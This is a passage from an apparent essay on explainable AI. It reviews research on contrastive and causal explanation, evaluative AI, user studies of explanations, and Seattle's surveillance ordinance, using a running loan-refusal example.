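Her question could have a different foil. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish contrasts between two properties of one thing, between two things, and between two times. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her, the answer is that either a higher income or a clean record would have changed the outcome. But if she asks why it refused her this year after approving her last year, the answer may be that it has raised its cut-off. A method that only varies her inputs to the current formula would not reveal that.

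Some experiments support the emphasis on contrast. In one that Miller reports, Chin-Parker and Cantelon showed people robots from different categories. Some participants described the robots, while others explained why a robot belonged to its category. The first group mentioned significantly more features, and the second concentrated on the features that distinguished the categories.

That result shows that people use contrasts when they explain, but not that they want only contrasts. Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every why-question has a hidden foil. In their view, people also ask out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and then want an unbroken chain of causes. Some people interviewed by Schmude and colleagues asked what an algorithm's owners intended by using it, which is hard to read as a question about two outcomes. Miller's claim that people request only contrastive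 explanations is therefore too strong, though contrast probably covers most complaints about a decision.

A practical difficulty is that people often leave the foil unstated. Miller suggests assuming that they mean the normal case. A program that flags glaucoma, for example, could compare the patient with typical people who don't have the disease. But in the loan example, the bank might choose a typical approved applicant who earns £40,000 and talk about income, when the person was thinking of a colleague who earns the same as they do.

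### Choosing a few causes from many

Even a short story contains more causes than anyone would list. The psychologist Denis Hilton mapped the causes in a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash and found a chain of over 20 events and 30 causes. People mention only one or two causes when they explain an event, and according to Miller, they choose them in fairly predictable ways.

The crash story comes from an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Mr Jones dies when a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car. In one version, he has taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view along the beach. In the other, he has taken his normal route but left early. Participants imagined that they belonged to his family and completed a sentence beginning "if only". Those who read the first version more often changed the route, and those who read the second more often changed the departure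 time. When asked to sympathise with the teenager's family instead, participants more often changed something the teenager had done.

People also favour causes that somebody could have controlled. Girotto and colleagues wrote a story about a Mr Bianchi, who comes home late and finds his wife unconscious; she later dies. Four things delay him. Three, such as unusual traffic, are outside his control, and the fourth is his decision to stop at a bar. When participants imagined how the outcome could have been different, they overwhelmingly changed the stop at the bar, whatever the order of events.

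Norms also affect what people call a cause. Samland and Waldmann told participants about a department where only administrative assistants may take pens from the stationery cupboard. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and none are left. The two actions contributed equally to the shortage, but participants rated the professor's as more than three times as strong a cause. Hilton suggests that people in such studies take "cause" to mean something closer to "responsible".

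A background condition is the opposite of an abnormal cause. The 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger required both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere. Hilton and Slugoski point out that the seals are the better explanation, because oxygen is present at every launch and most shuttles do not have faulty seals.

Computer scientists have tried to formalise part of this. Chockler and Halpern define a cause's responsibility for an outcome as

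responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before removing the cause reversed the outcome. For the loan applicant, a clean record alone would have reversed the refusal, so N is 0 and the missed payment has a responsibility of 1. The same is true of her low income. If she had missed two payments, wiping out one of them would still have left her score at 3, below the cut-off of 4. Each missed payment would then have N = 1 and a responsibility of ½. Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested the formula with teams that won or lost a game by counting triangles. It predicted how players shared out responsibility better than a simple counterfactual model, and better than a measure of how far each player's count was from the truth.

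Income and the missed payment tie under the formula, but people would tend to pick the missed payment because it is probably unusual, partly under the applicant's control, and a breach of an agreement. They would therefore tend to blame the applicant. The bank also chose to deduct three points for each missed payment and to set the cut-off at 4, but people would overlook those choices, like the oxygen, because they apply to every applicant. If the applicant wants to know whether the bank's rule is fair, an explanation that feels natural to her may leave out the part she ought to question.

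Miller also writes that if an explanation is meant to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes serve better than the true cause. He is describing a conflict between the explainer's goals and the listener's, but a bank could easily take it as advice.

One study in Miller's review also counts against short explanations. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether what they stated was correct) and completeness (whether they included all the causes). Explanations that were both sound and complete gave people the most accurate understanding of the recommender, though they took more effort. Participants liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification. Selecting only a few causes generally produces explanations of this kind. However, these participants were learning how a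 whole system worked, and a person with one question about one decision may need less.

### Causes and probabilities

Miller also finds that "probabilities probably don't matter", though he adds that truth and likelihood do. He argues that a statistical pattern rarely satisfies someone who wants to know why a particular thing happened. In his example, a student asks why she got 50% in an exam. Telling her that most students scored about 50% would not help. Explaining why most students did badly would be better, and explaining the reason for her own mark would be better still.

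People also seem to prefer simple explanations to probable ones. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who has gained weight and feels tired and nauseous. She might have stopped exercising, caught mononucleosis and picked up a stomach virus, or she might be pregnant. Participants preferred pregnancy, the single cause that explained all three symptoms.

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo saw that this preference could be sensible. If each of the four conditions has a 10% chance and they are independent, pregnancy has a probability of 0.1 and the other three together have 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. She therefore ran a similar experiment in which the combination of separate diseases was more likely than the single one. Participants who weren't told how common each disease was chose the simpler explanation. Those who were told still leaned towards it, but less strongly, and the combination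 had to be much more likely before they chose it. The bias shrank again when she gave participants the combined probability so that they didn't have to work it out.

The line between causes and statistics is harder to draw for a scoring model than in Miller's examples. The generalisation "people who miss payments default more often" doesn't explain why a particular applicant would default, but it may well explain why the bank's formula deducts points for missed payments.

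### Explaining as conversation

Hilton divides explaining into two stages. The explainer first works out why something happened, then fills a gap in another person's knowledge. The second stage is a conversation, so Hilton expects it to follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative talk. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for, say as much as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear.

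Miller reports an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues in which people adjusted their explanations to what they thought the listener already knew. Participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to another person. Some believed that this listener already knew about George's character, others that the listener knew the circumstances of the fight, and others that the listener knew neither. Participants picked the unusual causes that they thought the listener had not heard about.

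This complicates the advice to mention whatever is abnormal. The loan applicant may remember her missed payment but not know the bank's rule, under which it lowered her score by three points. A loan officer who hasn't yet read her file knows the rule but not about the missed payment, so a single list of weights would not suit both of them.

Long lists can also distort people's judgments, because irrelevant facts can weaken the influence of relevant ones. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David. Some learned only his weekly study time, given as either 3 or 31 hours. Others also received irrelevant facts about him, and they made less extreme predictions whether the figure was 3 or 31. In a later study, the researchers told participants that a random process had selected the facts, and the effect disappeared. People had apparently assumed that nobody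 would mention a fact without a reason. If a bank lists 20 inputs, most of them with tiny weights, people may likewise assume that it had a reason to mention each one.

A real conversation also lets the listener object. Antaki and Leudar found that most statements in people's explanations defend a claim, for example that a supposed cause was present. The applicant might reply that she never missed a payment, and a bar chart can't respond to that. Some early programs came closer to conversation, such as EDGE, which Alison Cawsey built in the early 1990s. It explained complex subjects in a dialogue and kept a record of what the user seemed to know. She tried it on only a few people and did not compare it with anything else, so it is hard to tell how much the dialogue helped.

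### Reasons, causes and machines

People explain deliberate actions differently from accidents. The psychologist Bertram Malle, whose model Miller considers the most complete in this area, distinguishes the kinds of explanation below. The examples assume that a human loan officer made the decision.

| Kind of explanation | What it cites | Why did the officer refuse the loan? |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The beliefs and desires behind an intention | She thought the applicant would default and wanted to avoid a loss |
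| Causal history of a reason | The background that led to those beliefs and desires | She is cautious by temperament |
| Enabling factor | What made it possible to carry out the intention | She had the authority to refuse |
| Mere cause | What produced an unintentional event | She clicked the wrong button |

People also use this vocabulary for things that aren't human. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen, and viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. People describe organisations this way too, and O'Laughlin and Malle found that they attribute even more intention to a group acting together than to an individual. An applicant who asks why "the bank" refused her is therefore likely to expect a reason.

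The three-point deduction in the scoring formula is a mere cause, while the reasons belong to whoever chose the formula. Miller proposes that a system's fixed objective, such as always minimising cost, could take the place of a personality trait in Malle's scheme. The analogy works, but it may obscure the fact that somebody chose the objective.

It is also unclear whether people want human-style explanations from machines. De Graaf and Malle argued that people will expect them because they assign human traits to machines. In Heider and Simmel's experiment, people readily described moving shapes in human terms, but they were not relying on the shapes for advice. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) surveyed clinicians about several explanation methods and found that their preferences depended on the setting. In intensive care and surgery, they preferred methods that present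 the key information quickly. One participant thought that written reasoning went deeper and would suit clinicians if they had more time.

### Evidence for and against

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, extended his criticism to contrastive explanation itself, at least as systems use it to support decisions. He contrasts an imaginary friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to do and then justifies it, with one called Prudence, who asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. Most decision-support software resembles Bluster. If a doctor asks why the software recommended diagnosis A rather than B, a contrastive explanation gives the case for A and the case against B. It omits the evidence for B, which may be the right diagnosis. When Miller polled the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred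 Bluster, though people listening to his argument are not a neutral sample.

Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", gives evidence on whichever hypotheses the user wants to examine and need not recommend any of them. He sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible conditions to three. When the doctor selects one, say basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists evidence for it, such as the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding, and evidence against it, such as the lesion's asymmetric shape. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes working software of this kind for images of skin cancer.

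Miller bases evaluative AI on research into expert judgement. In a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did little better. Trainees who formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Miller recommends evaluative AI only for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think. He concedes that it takes more effort, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

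Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the idea into a calculation called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and an observation x,

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

A positive value supports the hypothesis and a negative value counts against it. Suppose 10% of the bank's borrowers who repaid had missed an earlier payment, compared with 40% of those who defaulted. The applicant's missed payment then has a weight of log(0.1/0.4) = −1.39 for the hypothesis that she will repay, using natural logarithms. If 45% of those who repaid and 30% of those who defaulted earned about £30,000, her income has a weight of log(0.45/0.3) = +0.41. If nine in ten borrowers repay, the starting value is log 9 = 2.20. The total is 1.22, which gives a 77% chance of repayment, provided the two pieces of evidence are independent. A loan officer who knows that the missed payment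 was the bank's own mistake can ignore it, which raises the chance to 93%.

To test the approach, Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second saw only that evidence. The third saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, but no recommendation. The third group made the best judgements, on a score that also accounts for confidence, and took no longer. When the model was wrong, 53% of the third group's answers agreed with it, compared with 74% in the recommendation group. But when the model was right, the third group disagreed with it 24% of the time, compared with 18% for the recommendation group.

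The researchers' choice of questions favoured evaluative AI, because the model got half of them wrong. The third group gained at most 21 percentage points when the model was wrong and lost 7 when it was right. If those rates held for a better model, recommendations would produce more correct answers once the model was wrong less than about a quarter of the time. People can also be misled by the evidence when they aren't given a recommendation. In a follow-up where people wrote down their reasoning, the evidence for one expensive house pointed to a medium price, and everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium.

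Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from evaluative AI. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that someone's income was above the median, based on 20 personal characteristics. The evaluative group could click two buttons to see the evidence for and against. Their estimates had the worst average score of the five groups, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Only 63% of them opened the evidence in every round. When describing their reasoning, participants without AI mentioned about three characteristics, while the evaluative group mentioned fewer than two, so the evidence may have replaced some of that group's own thinking.

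The number of options in each task may help explain the results. With three prices, evidence against one leaves two to compare, but with only two possible answers, evidence against one is also evidence for the other, so seeing both sides adds little. Kornowicz's participants also made only four estimates each, and he suggests testing decisions with more than two options.

The newest test looked at how people decide as well as how often they are right. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. The AI help was right 70% of the time. They analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell the two cases apart (d′) from the amount of evidence they require before answering yes (c):

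d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that the person detects, F is the share of absent themes that they wrongly report, and Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Someone with H = 50% and F = 10% has a d′ of 1.28 and a c of 0.64. Someone with H = 60% and F = 15% has almost the same d′, 1.29, but a lower c, 0.39. The second person is about as good at telling real themes from absent ones, but says yes more readily.

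Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs. But c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower for people who saw recommendations than for people without AI, while it did not change significantly for those who saw only evidence. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. Yet people without AI had a c of about 1.16, which means they were very reluctant to say yes. The recommendations therefore moved people closer to the neutral value of zero. Whether that is harmful depends on which error is worse. In Benk and Miller's example of identifying a criminal suspect, a lower threshold means more false accusations. In screening for a treatable disease, it might be an improvement.

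Together, the studies give evaluative AI modest support at best. It can make people less likely to follow a wrong recommendation, but decisions improved in only one of the three experiments, and Miller was an author of that one. All three tested members of the public on unfamiliar tasks, but Miller designed the approach for experts making consequential decisions.

### A question, and somebody to ask

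The loan officer in these examples sits in front of the software and knows what it is for. Miller's earlier account similarly assumes that the person receiving an explanation knows there is a program to ask. In his model dialogue, a person begins by asking a program that sorts pictures of spiders and insects why it labelled a picture as a spider rather than a beetle (the foil).

According to the research Miller reviews, people mostly ask for explanations when something surprises them. A letter refusing a loan may be surprising enough, but the applicant can only ask why she was refused when her colleague was approved if she happens to hear about the colleague's loan. The alternative she has in mind, which Miller calls the foil, also depends on who she thinks made the decision. If she believes a clerk read her file, she may ask why the clerk didn't phone her about a missed payment before refusing.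 But a formula made the decision, and phoning was not one of its possible outputs, so comparing its inputs can't answer her question.

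## Have AI explanations been shown to help people?

Miller complained that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves. Recent counts of published papers suggest that most researchers still don't test their explanations on other people, and experiments with people have had mixed results.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) is the largest count of how many explainable AI papers test their explanations on people. The team searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers and preprints on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. The team read those 253 and excluded 16 that did not present a method. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested their explanations on people. That is 54% of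 the 237 and 0.7% of the whole collection.

The 0.7% is almost certainly too low, because Suh and colleagues counted the other 18,001 papers as having no human study without reading them. Their search terms also left out "user study", a very common name for such an experiment, so the search would have missed any paper that used only that name. They accept that their criteria are imprecise and point out that even a tenfold error would leave the figure at 7%.

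Moshkovitz and colleagues found a higher figure when they analysed 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. Of these papers, 77% introduced new methods, 11% included user studies and 11% formally defined what the explanation should achieve. Another measure, faithfulness, does not require participants, and 56% of the papers claimed to test it. The percentages come from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With so few checks spread over 20 questions, the accuracy of the user-study figure is uncertain.

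The two figures differ mainly because one team relied on certain phrases in titles and abstracts, while the other asked a direct question about every paper. The teams also drew on different literatures. Scopus covers every discipline, including sciences where researchers use explanations to make discoveries and may have no reason to test them on users, and Suh and colleagues left out workshop papers. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from top AI conferences, in which one in five evaluated explanations with users. For machine learning conferences, a share between a tenth and a fifth is therefore more believable than one below 1%. Neither recent count is a good guide to human-computer interaction research, where user studies are more common.

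Many of the existing tests are weak. Of the 128 human studies that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Some researchers simply asked participants whether an explanation was explainable, or compared the explanation with an obviously worse one that contained grammatical errors.

People who use explanation methods at work seldom test them on users either. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Only four had run a user study, and eight had either assumed the explanations were faithful or not checked. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. They more often chose a method because it was easy to implement (18 people) or popular (16) than because rigorous research supported it (10).

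### Understanding and trust

An explanation can make people feel better informed without improving their decisions. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), drawing on a review of 73 papers, treats understanding, trust, usefulness and performance as related but distinct outcomes, none of which can substitute for another. Researchers also distinguish trust (a person's confidence in a system) from reliance (whether the person acts on its output). According to *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, they usually measure trust by asking people and reliance by observing their behavior. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 publications that measured trust, 23 that measured how well users did the task, and only two that measured reliance.

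Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether explanations improve understanding, even when the explanations were similar. According to Schmude and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found that interactive explanations helped lay people understand an algorithm for student admissions. Bove and colleagues later found the opposite with interactive explanations for car insurance. Bertrand and colleagues tested Shapley-based explanations of a robo-adviser, a program that recommends investments, and found that they neither improved people's understanding nor helped them judge when to trust the recommendations. People's preferences don't reliably show which explanations they understand. In a study by Szymanski and colleagues, lay users preferred a visual explanation to a written one but had trouble reading it correctly.

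Raising trust seems easier. In an experiment in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people who could interact with counterfactual explanations reported substantially more trust than people who saw static explanations, and felt they understood more. But both results are self-reported, and people may trust explanations that contain no useful information. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues cite research in which people trusted such placebo explanations about as much as genuine ones.

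More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Martens and colleagues give the example of a lender that tells a refused applicant she would have been approved if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for a smaller loan. This is true, but the lender withholds the fact that the model would also have approved her if she had been a man. She might find the explanation clear and trust the lender more, without learning of her best reason to complain.

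Explanations can also reduce trust. When a chatbot produced sexist output and then explained why, some people saw the explanation as an excuse that shifted the blame to the training data. Afroogh and colleagues count this among the ways explanations backfire, but they accept that a loss of trust can be a success if it teaches people when not to rely on a system.

### Better decisions

The best summary of whether explanations improve decisions comes from Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. He combined 33 experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between fixed options and each choice was either right or wrong. Because the tasks differed, he expressed every result as a standardised difference:

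g = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual participants vary, and the full formula includes a correction for small samples. Haag made two comparisons:

| People who saw AI predictions with explanations, compared with | Participants | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
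| People who saw AI predictions only | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores follow a normal curve, a g of 0.52 means that the average person given AI predictions and explanations did better than about 70% of people given no help. A g of 0.09 means that the average person given both did better than about 54% of people given only predictions, where 50% would mean no difference. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the predictions.

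Even the small effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment for risk of bias, including whether the researchers had assigned people to groups properly and might have reported results selectively. In the comparison with predictions alone, g was 0.28 for experiments with a high risk of bias but only 0.05 for those with a low risk, too little to distinguish from zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference, so the results don't suggest that switching from feature attributions to counterfactuals would solve the problem.

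An average effect near zero can hide gains when the AI is right and losses when it is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the two cases separately. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from an invented language model, "Theta". Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of supporting detail, links to sources, both, or neither. The paragraphs argued for the answer without trying to show how the model had reached it, so the experiment tested the kind of explanation chatbot users normally see, not methods such as LIME.

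| What participants saw | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the accuracy for right and wrong answers. It is low because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. That choice probably also explains why participants who saw only an answer agreed more often with the wrong ones, since these matched what they already believed.

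Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, by 11 percentage points when it was right and by almost 5 when it was wrong, so overall accuracy went up slightly. If those rates held elsewhere, explanations would improve the accuracy of people using any model that is right more than about 30% of the time. But explanations also made errors harder to catch. When Theta was wrong, an explanation raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.5 on a 7-point scale and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

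Sources worked better, as people agreed with Theta's right answers more often than its wrong ones only when it gave links, even though they clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation visibly contradicted itself. One wrong explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. An explanation of the same error without the contradiction would presumably have misled more people.

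Experts can also miss an AI's errors. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, whose accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a deliberately biased AI that gave explanations. The biased predictions alone could have caused the fall, so it doesn't show that the explanations made matters worse. But the explanations weren't enough to alert the clinicians to the bias, which is one of the main things people expect explanations to do.

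*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) also reports that explanations based on rules or similar past cases often persuaded people to follow predictions, including incorrect ones. It cites a survey of user studies by Rong and colleagues, who found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance. They blamed this mainly on differences in how researchers ran their evaluations.

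### What affected people ask

In most of these experiments, the participant makes the decision with the AI's help. A job seeker or loan applicant instead wants to judge or challenge a decision that someone else makes. Schmude and his co-authors have studied people in this position twice, using an algorithm that a private company developed for Austria's public employment agency, the AMS, between 2015 and 2021. The agency put the algorithm on hold after legal objections and never used it in regular operation.

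The AMS algorithm estimated a job seeker's chance of finding work from attributes such as age, gender, citizenship and education. It compared each person with a standard group, young men with secondary schooling, and added up the weights of the differences to get a total s. It then turned the total into a percentage:

chance = 100 / (1 + e^(−s))

A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 1 gives 73%. Simple rules then put the person in a group with high, medium or low prospects, and an employee confirmed or corrected the result. The group determined how much support the person would receive. Caring for relatives counted in the calculation only for women.

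Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, explained this process to 30 people, including five job seekers and five employment professionals. Everyone saw a flowchart about Hannah, a fictional job seeker. Ten read written comments on it, ten talked it through with a researcher and ten clicked through an interactive version. All 30 then predicted how several other people would fare and discussed whether the results were fair.

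Everyone could give at least a basic opinion on fairness, but people who had struggled with the explanation gave less developed reasons. One car mechanic called a classification fair because he had been "of the same opinion". The group with written comments had the most difficulty, although most of its members had a university education. Groups of ten are too small to show that conversation works better, but the result fits Miller's view of explanation as a dialogue.

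In the later study, Schmude and colleagues reversed the procedure and let affected people choose what to ask. Their starting point was the XAI Question Bank, a list of questions that Liao and colleagues had collected from AI practitioners. Twelve of the 24 participants considered the AMS algorithm and the other twelve the health-monitoring wristband. Before voting on whether to adopt it, each had 15 minutes to ask questions without any prompts. For another 15 minutes, they could consult a shortened version of the practitioners' list. The team then sorted all the questions, keeping Liao's categories where they fitted and adding new ones where they did not. The result was the XAI Novice Question Bank:

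| Topic | Questions asked | Examples of what people wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| The system's specifications | 187 | Which attributes it considers, what errors it makes |
| Its use in practice | 89 | How it fits into an organisation, how to operate it |
| Its context | 69 | Why anyone wants to introduce it, who is responsible |
| Its data | 43 | Where the data came from, whether they are safe |

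The totals overstate people's interest in technical matters. Participants asked many of the questions about specifications, and most of those about data, only after seeing the practitioners' list. Without it, they asked more about what the system was for and what it would do in practice. The practitioners' list had no equivalent for any of the 13 kinds of question about use and context.

No category in the bank covers whether an algorithm is present. Nobody had a reason to ask, because the researchers had begun by describing the system. Many people did ask about its role. Twenty-eight questions were about how the system would fit into existing structures, including who could see the data and how someone could correct a result. Another 14 were about who would use it and how it would affect relationships, mostly those between job seekers and their counsellors. One counsellor asked whether she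 could still get to know people through conversation. The bank is therefore good evidence that people care about an algorithm's role once they know about it, but it cannot show how many would think to ask about one if nobody had told them it was there.

After getting answers, four people rated their understanding higher, six rated it lower and most reported no change, yet nine became more confident in their vote. A lower rating may be a sign of progress, since one participant said that talking had made her realise she did not understand the system. Some answers also gave people reasons to object. A counsellor asked what "regional labour market" meant in the AMS algorithm, learned that it partly stood for where a job seeker lived, and called it discriminatory.

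Neither study tested whether explanations help someone challenge a real decision. That would require following people through an appeal and comparing outcomes between those who received an explanation and those who did not.

### Disagreement about what has gone wrong

Researchers who accept that the evidence is disappointing disagree about the cause. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field has worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what an explanation is for and how to tell whether it succeeded. For example, a heatmap that correctly highlights a lesion in a breast scan does not help a radiologist who has already seen the lesion and needs to decide what to do next. They want each paper to define its goal, make claims that an experiment could refute, test whether the explanation accurately reflects how the model works, name a real use and evaluate the explanation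 with its intended users.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability has no measure of progress comparable to the shared tests on which deep learning researchers could see their predictions improving. They are replying to the objection that deep learning also advanced through trial and error, with theory following later. Haag's results support them, because after years of new methods, the type of explanation still makes no detectable difference to people's decisions.

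Karimi (2026) argues in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that there is a correct explanation to compare methods with, the true causal model of whatever the question is about, and that the field has hardly tried to find it. Many researchers instead think that methods conflict because no correct explanation exists. A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable's value in terms of its direct causes and outside influences, so it can predict what would happen if someone changed one of the variables. Karimi sorts the field's questions into six kinds, two each about data, models and decisions, and argues that complete answers require the true causal model.

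Karimi's theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because he defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model. But he is right that the bank's formula leaves out what else changes when an applicant moves to a better-paid job, so a counterfactual based on the formula alone may be bad advice for her. Nobody has a complete causal model of a borrower's life, and Karimi acknowledges that such models are hard to obtain. It is easier to find out how the bank's software handled her file, because the relevant causes are inside the software and somebody can inspect them.

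Afroogh and colleagues go furthest, arguing that researchers should stop trying to win end users' trust by explaining black boxes. They see a paradox in which an explanation faithful to a large neural network is too complicated for most people, while one simple enough to follow misrepresents the network. They would rather have experts verify and certify that a system works. Their example is the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. They exclude interpretable models from this criticism and accept that explanation tools help developers find faults.

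The paradox applies to complete explanations but not to every useful one. "You would have got the loan with an income of £35,000" leaves out nearly everything about a complicated model, yet it can be exactly true, and anyone who can run the model can check it. Certification also doesn't show whether a particular decision was right. Even if a bank proved that its software is right about 95% of applicants, a refused applicant would not know whether she was among the other 5%.

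Practitioners' experience is some evidence against abandoning the tools. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of the 34 respondents said explanations had helped significantly and another 11 said moderately. But people who found the tools useful may have been more willing to answer, and earlier research by Kaur and colleagues found that some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The survey is compatible with Haag's meta-analysis because the two concern different uses of explanations. Most respondents wanted to find patterns in data, build trust or debug a model, while Haag measured whether people classified individual cases correctly.

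People debugging a model can also check the explanation. An engineer who reads that a classifier depends on the word "Posting" can delete the word, run the classifier again and see whether the output changes. If the explanation is misleading, she loses an afternoon. An applicant refused by a bank usually can't run the bank's model and has to take the explanation on trust.

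## Why might someone need to identify an algorithm before it can be explained?

The claim that an algorithm has to be identified before it can be explained grew out of a case in Seattle. The officials who had to describe the city's surveillance technology to residents did not recognise that it contained algorithms, so they had no reason to explain any.

### The algorithms Seattle's staff missed

Seattle's council first regulated surveillance equipment in 2013, because of concerns about drones and waterfront cameras. That law covered only equipment. In 2016 the police department caused public concern by acquiring two tools for monitoring social media, and the council replaced the law the following year. Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 125376* (2017) applies to any device or software intended mainly for observing or analysing identifiable people in a way likely to raise concerns about civil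 liberties, racial equity or social justice.

Before a department acquires such a technology, it must hold a public meeting, write a surveillance impact report and get the council's approval. Departments also had to list the surveillance technologies they already used, and the city's chief technology officer combined their lists into a master list.

The ordinance requires a department's impact report to describe what the technology can do, what data it is likely to generate, who will use it, how long the department will keep the data, what it will cost, and how it may affect civil rights and marginalised communities. It does not require the report to cover algorithms or their error rates. The closest provision concerns a separate annual review, which should examine how the police use surveillance technology to predict people's behaviour. A conscientious official could therefore complete an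 impact report without considering whether the technology contained an algorithm.

Young, Katell and Krafft (2019), in *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, studied the ordinance and found that officials had missed algorithms. The study's summary says that staff failed to identify them "in notable cases". *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019), a preprint that all three researchers also worked on, makes the stronger claim that staff did not consider any of the city's surveillance technologies to be algorithmic, although several used machine learning to recognise faces or printed characters. The weaker claim is safer to rely on, and it is sufficient because the argument requires only that some officials missed some algorithms.

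People can overlook the algorithm in an automatic licence plate reader because the device looks like a camera. It takes pictures, but its software also finds the characters in each picture, identifies them and compares the result with a list of wanted plates. Some readers do not register which state issued a plate, so Katell and colleagues warn that the software could mistake a driver from Arizona for one from Pennsylvania with a similar plate number. Seattle's staff concentrated on what their technologies collected and what this meant for privacy. Those concerns are sensible for a camera, but they would not lead anyone to ask how often the software misreads a plate.

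These officials were much better placed than a loan applicant to recognize an algorithm, because they knew which technologies the city owned and had a legal duty to describe them.

### Designing the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit

In January 2019, the researchers first proposed a tool to help policymakers identify algorithmic systems, with a checklist of warning signs. Their main partner, the Washington branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), encouraged them to design for community organisers instead. Two other groups joined: Densho, which preserves the history of the wartime incarceration of Japanese Americans, and the state branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations. The team showed these partners drafts over the summer, then paid three panels of activists to criticise the results. The panellists worked on racial justice, immigrants' rights and the rights of formerly incarcerated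 people.

The team also met regularly with five members of a data science lab, whose advice conflicted with the organisers'. The data scientists wanted rich descriptions that correctly named machine learning concepts such as clustering and classification, while the organisers found such language overwhelming. The team mostly sided with the organisers, cutting the technical material and adding questions about how people use a system, such as whether anyone trains operators on its accuracy.

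Krafft, Young and colleagues (2021), in *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates*, describe the finished version. Its flowchart takes the user through yes-or-no questions, which amount to the following:

- Does the technology record input data, or do something in response to it?
- Does it make guesses, predictions or suggestions, or help people make them?
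- Does it label or change data, find patterns in them, or identify people, places or actions?
- Does it draw on other recorded data, such as databases, maps or social media profiles?

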